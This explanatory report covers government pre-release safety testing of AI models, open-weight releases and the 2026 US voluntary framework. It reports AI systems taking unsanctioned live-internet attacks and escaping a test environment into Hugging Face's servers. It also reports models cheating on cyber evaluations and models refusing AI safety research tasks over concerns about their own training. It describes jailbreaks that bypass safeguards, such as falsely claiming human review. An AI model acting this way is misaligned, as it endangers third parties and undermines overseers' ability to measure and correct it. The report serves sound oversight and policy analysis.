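# Government Voluntary Safety Testing of AI Models and Whether Open-Source Developers Can Be Required to Take Part

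## What government safety testing is and what makes a model open

In government safety testing of AI models, a public body examines what a new model can do and how well its protections against misuse work, usually before the developer releases it to the public. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST and describes itself as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the testing. Both institutes work by agreement with developers, and a developer that declines to hand over a model breaks no law in either country.

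Most of the difficulty arises when a developer plans to release a powerful model that anyone can download, alter and run without further contact with the developer. The question is whether a government may insist on testing the model before its release.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the downloadable version by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking abilities and published their results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or to carry out offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reported. The findings appeared four days before the planned release date, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*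 (Park, 2026). Neither institute had the power to hold back the release, and Moonshot went ahead. About a week later, US officials told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test downloadable models under its new voluntary scheme, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

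Moonshot published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, owned or rented, can run and change the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if users can reach it only through servers run by its developer or by a host the developer has licensed.

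Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models. A developer may let nobody outside use the model, as Google did with Flamingo, or offer it only through an application, as with Midjourney v7. It may let customers' software send requests to the model through a programming interface (Anthropic's Claude 4). It may also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own purposes, while the weights stay on the developer's machines (OpenAI's GPT-5). These four levels count as closed. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, which means users get the weights but not the training data or training code. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, came with data and code as well, under a licence that restricts some uses. A fully open model has no such restrictions.

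In the strict sense, "open source" requires much more than making a model available to download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. Under version 1.0, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, provided it describes that data in full.

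A presentation for the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, noted that none of the top commercial releases fitted the definition. Kimi K3 does not seem to fit it either. TechInformed reported that its licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry Moonshot's branding.

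The distinction can determine which models a law covers. A rule that exempted "open-source" models, as the Initiative defines them, would exempt almost none of the most capable ones, whereas an exemption for "open-weight" models would cover Kimi K3. In the debate over testing, "open-source developer" usually means any person or organisation that publishes weights, whatever the licence, and this report uses the term that way for convenience.

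Publishing a model's weights also weakens the developer's safeguards against misuse. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy normally comes without them. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a user can undo it by training the model further. The developer also cannot recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined misuser needs only a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread across borders and nobody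 can reverse them.

The same freedom makes open weights valuable. Researchers can study a model they cannot afford to train, developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and a hospital or law firm can run it without sending confidential records to anyone.

Someone who further trains or otherwise alters published weights produces a derivative model. According to the OSPO Alliance presentation, developers had already made thousands of Llama derivatives by January 2025 without Meta's training code. A test of the original model provides only limited evidence about a derivative, because the alteration may have removed a refusal or added a skill. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when somebody modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

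### What the tests measure

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks that an attacker would want done and record how far it gets. The tasks usually involve hacking or developing biological and chemical weapons. In May 2024, UK AISI said it was also testing whether models' safeguards worked and how well models acted as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

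Cyber skills are the easiest to score. UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. In late 2023 models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time. Two years later the figure was 50%, and during 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks at the level of an expert with more than ten years' experience. Biological skills are harder to score because testers cannot responsibly have a model help build a weapon to see whether it works. Developers instead try to estimate how much a model would add to what a novice could do alone. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help, and released those models with additional safeguards.

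That response makes sense for a closed model. For an open-weight model, testers have to assume that somebody will strip the safeguards, so the underlying ability matters far more to the decision to release. Published evaluations therefore report ability and safeguards separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It called the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

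A gap of about four months in cyber ability is in line with British findings. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays about the same, a hacking skill that testers find in a closed model today will probably be available in a downloadable model within a year, whatever the closed model's developer does about it.

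A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

### Four duties: to report, to submit, to wait, to obtain approval

People who argue over "mandatory testing" often mean different things by it. A government could impose any of four obligations on a developer, alone or in combination.

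| Duty | What the developer must do | When it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| To report | Tell the government about the model and about its own tests of it | At any time, provided it reports as the rule requires |
| To submit to testing | Give government testers access to the model | At any time, unless the rule also sets a wait |
| To wait for the result | Hold the release for a fixed period or until the testers finish | When the wait ends, whatever the testers found |
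| To obtain approval | Hold the release until an official permits it | Only with permission |

Reporting is the lightest of these. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their own safety tests, but did not stop them from releasing the models. A start-up that releases open-weight models could comply with such a requirement by submitting a few documents.

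Once a developer publishes an open model's weights, government testers can download them like anyone else. A duty to provide the model therefore matters only if it requires access before publication or covers material the developer has not released, such as records of how it trained the model.

A mandatory waiting period gives testers the time they need but no power to block a release. Under a 30-day rule, a company that learns on day 30 that its model writes working exploits may still publish it on day 31. If the model is closed, the government has some room to act after release. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's model Fable after its release, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised as arbitrary and unconnected to any formal testing. Once an open model has been widely downloaded, nobody who received such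 an order could carry it out. If the government can't block the release of open weights, it can only try to persuade the developer and make whatever preparations it can during the wait.

Approval amounts to licensing. Tech Policy Press reported that some US officials had likened their planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs for sale. The section on frontier models in the order that President Trump signed in June 2026 cannot be read as authorising a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without invoking an existing statute or obtaining a new one from Congress.

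Any of the four can also take the form of a government request, which may be hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticizes the August 2026 framework on these grounds, calling it voluntary in name only.

### From the company pledges to December 2026

- **July 2023:** seven US companies pledged at the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts.
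- **October 2023:** President Biden signed his order on reporting.
- **November 2023:** governments held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- **2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic began to make models available for government testing before release, as the James Madison Institute notes.
- **2024:** the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, a finding recounted in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).
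- **January 2025:** President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office (Mondaq contrasts this with his later change of course).
- **May 2025:** the Commerce Department rescinded a rule that would have created an export-control category for model weights, according to the Harvard Law Review.
- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
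- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework within 60 days.
- **June 2026:** members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft that would suspend certain state AI laws, at a time when, as Pillsbury noted, California and New York were passing laws on frontier models.
- **26 June 2026:** OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to users whom the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).
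- **2 August 2026:** the European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act were due to begin, on the timetable given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- **3 August 2026:** a White House official said that the US framework was final, Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported.
- **4 August 2026:** officials showed companies a text that covered closed models only, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told them that an extension to open-weight models was under consideration, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.
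- **November 2026:** the administration refused to hand over key framework documents despite an earlier agreement to settle a records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and by early December it had announced no extension to open models.

### Who publishes weights

The phrase "open-source developer" covers people and organisations with little in common, and a testing rule would reach each of them differently.

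Large companies are the easiest developers for the government to reach. Meta publishes Llama, Alibaba publishes Qwen, and OpenAI, known for closed models, released two open-weight ones in August 2025. Such a company has a legal department, other products to protect and, often, government customers, so it is likely to take even an informal request seriously. It can also push back publicly. Microsoft (2026) hosts an open letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model.

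A start-up with far fewer people may publish a model as capable as a large developer's, and a month's delay or a secure testing site will cost it proportionately more. It may also not know what the government wants, because the White House did not plan to publish the August framework. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry could not tell which models the framework covered or where the thresholds lay. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

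A developer's location can matter more than its size. Moonshot is a start-up and Alibaba is a large company, but both are Chinese and don't have much reason to seek the US government's goodwill. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for their models.

Universities and research collaborations such as BigScience publish because publishing research is their job. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a rule with a high capability threshold would seldom cover a model that a university trained from scratch, though it could cover one that a laboratory adapted from someone else's strong model. A government's most practical way to influence these developers may be through the conditions on research grants.

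Anonymous fine-tuners download published weights, retrain them and upload the result under a username. Officials have nowhere to send them a notice and will rarely know that a release is coming, so a duty to submit such models before release would be close to unenforceable. A rule could more realistically apply to the hosting site, which can take the model down, or to the original developer, which can try the same kinds of retraining on its own model before publishing the weights.

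## How governments and developers arrange tests before release

Before release, only the developer of a closed model has a copy of it, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI can demand one. A test therefore starts with an agreement on what kind of access the testers will have, who may take part and where the work will happen. The testers run their tasks and report to the developer, who decides what to fix and when to release.

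### The agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American testing agreements in 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the agency renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not say which terms changed. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) identifies those partnerships as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It concludes that every major US frontier developer now takes part, but Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

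By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also cover joint research and testing after release.

Britain uses memoranda of understanding, which record what two sides intend to do but are not normally legally binding. It has signed them with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and all of them include a commitment to work with UK AISI. A separate research partnership with Google DeepMind, which began in December 2025, provides for shared data and joint publications. Microsoft made agreements with both UK AISI and its US counterpart in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents them as a way to combine government expertise with the company's experience of running AI systems at global scale.

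Both institutes limit what they test. In October 2024, UK AISI said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the day. In its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government had promised to consider open-source systems as well as those with access controls. The American centre concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

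The American testing agreements are with an institution that has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre now calls itself NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its website, but the testing agreements and most of its published assessments use the name CAISI. SecureWorld notes that the centre lacks permanent legal standing. One director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI can't be sure that the same people, or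 even the same office, will be there to test its next model.

### What the developer hands over

The simplest form of access is the programming interface that customers' software uses. This is enough to test whether the safeguards work, but it is a poor way to measure what the model could do without them, because testers learn little about the model's ability when it refuses a request.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Testers can then try the same task on the altered and commercial versions. If the altered model writes a working exploit and the commercial one refuses, the developer knows it is relying on the safeguards to prevent the commercial model from writing one.

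A developer could also hand over the weights, which would let the testers examine the model's internal workings without the developer watching. NIST did not mention weights in its announcement, but it said that the agreements support testing in classified environments. These environments are normally cut off from the public internet, so a developer presumably has to place a copy of its model inside one.

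Outside evaluators usually get limited access, technical information and time. With too little of any of these, they may miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one. Results also depend on how much computing power an AI agent may use on a task, which standard evaluations cap. UK AISI found that raising the cap changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. Two governments could therefore report different abilities for the same model if one allowed more computing power.

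### Who tests, and in what setting

CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI's remit also includes coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The main reason for the classified settings is probably that some of these bodies have knowledge about weapons that they could not use in an unclassified test.

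UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, described a team of two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations that helped with the evaluations.

A secure setting has to protect the developer's model from thieves and the outside world from the model. In July 2026, UK AISI's setting failed to protect the outside world. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. From 25 to 28 July, it tested models on two cyber challenges in a total of 122 runs. The technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, against what were in practice real people and organisations.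 The actions failed and, as far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed. Cyber Daily reported that the actions came from 10 of the runs and that one model took 17 of the 19 actions.

Staff noticed the activity on 28 July and began investigating within an hour. The technical report listed five possible contributing factors. Pinsent Masons says these included the open internet connection and the disabling of safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had built into their models. The testers had also never explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. UK AISI then changed its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). On 1 October, UK AISI described further security changes and the remaining work.

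The incident showed that removing a model's safeguards and connecting it to the internet makes a test more dangerous as well as more realistic. A government that required developers to submit their models would have to run such tests more often, on models it knew less about.

### What the published tests found

The American and British institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With access to bioinformatics tools, the model matched and at times exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. The testers also tried jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most cases.

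A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that o1 did worse than an earlier OpenAI model at general reasoning and coding, but about as well in biology.

SecureWorld describes the clearest example of a fix. Working with Anthropic, the American centre found that a user could get past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic patched both weaknesses. Such findings suit the voluntary system well because the developer wants to know about the flaw and can repair it on its own servers, even after release.

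It is much less certain whether such patches make safeguards robust. Raconteur describes a larger exercise on 22 anonymised models, in which 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once, and an attacker can keep trying. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks work across many different requests.

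The institute has also tested how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. Its researchers examined whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research. Nexairi's summary of the April 2026 paper reports no confirmed sabotage by any of them. However, the Opus preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused safety-related tasks, citing reasons such as the direction of the research or its connection with their own training. The models could not reliably tell the test from real use, and the Opus preview mentioned the possibility of being in a test, unprompted, less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. These results make the finding of no sabotage somewhat more credible, although it holds only for the situations the researchers built.

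Cyber test results have become more worrying with each generation of models. UK AISI runs simulations in which a model must carry out a long sequence of attack steps against a mock network. In spring 2026 it reported a significant improvement on these by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the simulations. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Those attempts took place only in simulations, but in the July incident Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack on the live internet.

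These scores may overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 UK AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

The testing methods are still under development. In late 2026 the American centre was inviting comments on draft practices for measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Comments close on 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

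### After the results

The testers give their findings to the developer. NIST describes the purpose as information-sharing and "driving voluntary product improvements". In its announcement, it mentions no power to hold a model back, no duty to tell CAISI about upcoming models and no deadline for submitting them. A developer could therefore sign an agreement and not submit a particular model for testing without contradicting anything NIST has described.

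In July 2026 a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The same story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could use the newest models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. So developers still decide on general release, but they may have lost control over who gets access before then.

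Few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations up to May 2026 are public. The named models whose assessments NIST lists for 2025 and 2026 come from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, Chinese developers that have signed no agreement. Companies that cooperate get their results largely in private. This privacy may be necessary for cooperation, since a developer would be slower to hand over an unreleased model if it expected a critical report on launch day. It also means that customers and researchers cannot check whether a test changed anything.

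UK AISI publishes more than CAISI, although it started slowly. When Raconteur published its article, AISI had issued only two detailed evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its tests, came out in December 2025, two years after testing began.

SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what gets released and how, rather than on how many models it has evaluated. There is little public evidence of such changes. It includes some repaired jailbreaks but no known case of a developer cancelling a release because of a government test.

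### The dispute over who tests first

In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them. In September 2026 the White House interrupted that sharing.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to UK AISI. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where frontier models were reviewed. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

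On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cyber policy for the president. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that "they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

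Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second setback for UK AISI that month.

There is a security argument for the American position. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American systems too, and a government may reasonably want time to repair them before more people have access. The argument is weaker when the other party is a close ally's testing institute. That institute had already worked on a pre-release version of an Anthropic model in 2025, and it might find flaws that the American testers miss.

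Most accounts, including the Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), describe a White House request. Anthropic appears to have complied. It had good reason to take the request seriously, because Stan notes that the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Britain had no comparable power over either company. Its early access to American models depended on the US government's consent as well as the developers'.

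UK AISI could still test models after their release, and on 28 September it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra. For an open-weight model, such a request would at most delay the British testers until the model's release.

The restriction lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that UK AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters attributed the news to the Telegraph and described the change as a softer stance on international safety work, and representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately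 respond to Reuters' questions.

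## The US framework of 2026 step by step

CAISI's agreements are one way for an American developer to show the government an unreleased model. President Trump created a second way on 2 June 2026 with his order on AI innovation and security. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, Tech Policy Press reported. Section 3, which covers testing, takes up less than a page of the official text the White House sent to the Federal Register.

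Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days to design the scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who was to act through the director of NIST. The section does not mention CAISI.

CAISI may also have lost some of its freedom to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about these reports on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI published its findings on Kimi K3 in July, so any pause either ended quickly or did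 not cover Chinese open-weight models.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

The agencies start by building a classified benchmarking process, a standard way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Section 3 does not cover biological or chemical weapons. A model that gave a novice real help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called CISA an agency "in tatters" after the administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Those losses probably leave more of the work to the NSA.

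The agencies then set a threshold, and the order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that reaches it. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. That phrase could refer only to where the threshold lies. For individual models, the order says just that developers may "engage the Federal Government", without naming an official. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. If the NSA director does both, a developer has no obvious place to dispute a result.

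Next, the developer asks whether a model still under development meets the threshold. It can't determine this alone because the benchmarks are secret. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A large company with security-cleared staff can probably handle discussions with the agencies, but a small one may not know it should be having them.

If the model does meet the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. If a developer finished a model and handed it over on 1 March, the government's head start would end by 31 March, when the trusted partners could have the model, but the order sets no date for public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first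 trusted partner. The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with cyber defence, including access to covered frontier models where appropriate. It also requires the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE.

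Together, these steps give defenders a head start, because the government and a selected group of organisations use a powerful hacking model to find and repair their own weaknesses before everyone else gets it. The scheme does much less to make the model safer. Section 3 does not mention testing the model's safeguards, and it sets no standard that a model must pass and no consequence for alarming results. Of the four duties set out earlier, the order invites developers to submit a model and to wait, and it leaves out approval.

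### What the clause against licensing excludes

Under Section 3(c), nothing "in this section" may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This rule applies to their development, publication, release and distribution, so it covers developers that post weights online as well as those that sell access.

Section 3(c) governs only the interpretation of section 3. No agency can cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not forbid licensing under another law. Section 5 also preserves agencies' authority under existing statutes. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which section 3(c) did not prevent.

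The clause also names only requirements to get permission. A compulsory report, or a compulsory test that could not block the release, would not clearly count as licensing, preclearance or permitting. Section 3 could not be the legal basis for such a duty, because the framework it describes is entirely voluntary, but 3(c) would not prevent Congress or an agency from imposing one on another legal basis.

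A developer also cannot enforce the clause, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that felt officials were treating the framework as a licensing requirement would have to sue under some other law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the substantial machinery it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review window.

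### What companies saw on 4 August

The 60-day deadline, counted from the signing, fell on 1 August. The White House said that it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the text with companies in Washington. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

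Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting and quoted in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which excludes open models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

The missing definition matters because "state-of-the-art" can be relative or absolute. If it means "among the best models of the day", the scheme will always cover a handful of developers, and a model will drop out once competitors overtake it, even if its hacking skill hasn't changed. If it means a fixed level of skill, more developers will reach that level every few months. The sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to stay outside the framework, which fits the relative reading better.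 The order's benchmark and threshold fit the absolute reading better.

The rest covers how models are handled during the 30 days. Employees would have limited access to the models, which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Developers have good reason to want these protections, because an unreleased frontier model is very valuable to a thief and the government would be holding several companies' models at once.

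Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, instead of a single office. This brings in more expertise, but it also gives more people access to each model and makes it harder to say who is responsible for the outcome.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a near-final model gives a better picture of what the public will get. But the review then falls in the weeks when the developer would otherwise be launching the product, and a serious flaw found at that stage is expensive to fix. An early version could be tested while the developer was still working on the model, without causing any delay.

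### The decision to keep the text secret

The order requires classified benchmarks but does not classify the framework itself, and it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so keeping it secret was a choice. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

The administration gave few reasons at first. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, it claimed that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. A White House official told reporters that the administration did not have to broadcast information "just because things are unclassified".

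There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the United States most. This case does not extend to the procedure, because publishing how long a review lasts, which offices take part, how a company applies and how it can contest a result would help an attacker very little.

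Critics have mostly focused on procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. On 9 September a coalition of more than two dozen groups from the left and the right, by Semafor's count, asked the president to publish the text. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they concede that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. In Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators had already asked for the standards the administration uses to restrict models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that clear rules would preserve companies' incentives to build and use trusted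 American models.

The secrecy also makes safety work harder in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI and two independent evaluation groups published detailed accounts on 26 August. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the framework, points out that outside evaluators can't tell whether the government's review looks for this kind of failure. They may therefore duplicate its tests or leave the same gap.

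### The attempt to obtain it

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request with four agencies. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asks for the complete text of the framework within 20 business days. When no documents came, the group sued on 1 September and asked the court for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release. It sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains why it distrusts the administration, which it accuses of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

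On 15 September the two sides told the court they had narrowed the request to four categories of record. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused, in a letter on behalf of all four agencies, to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
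|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information the government has properly classified for national security. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage". But in August the official treated the framework as unclassified. Either the government has since classified some of the text, or the official's description was incomplete.

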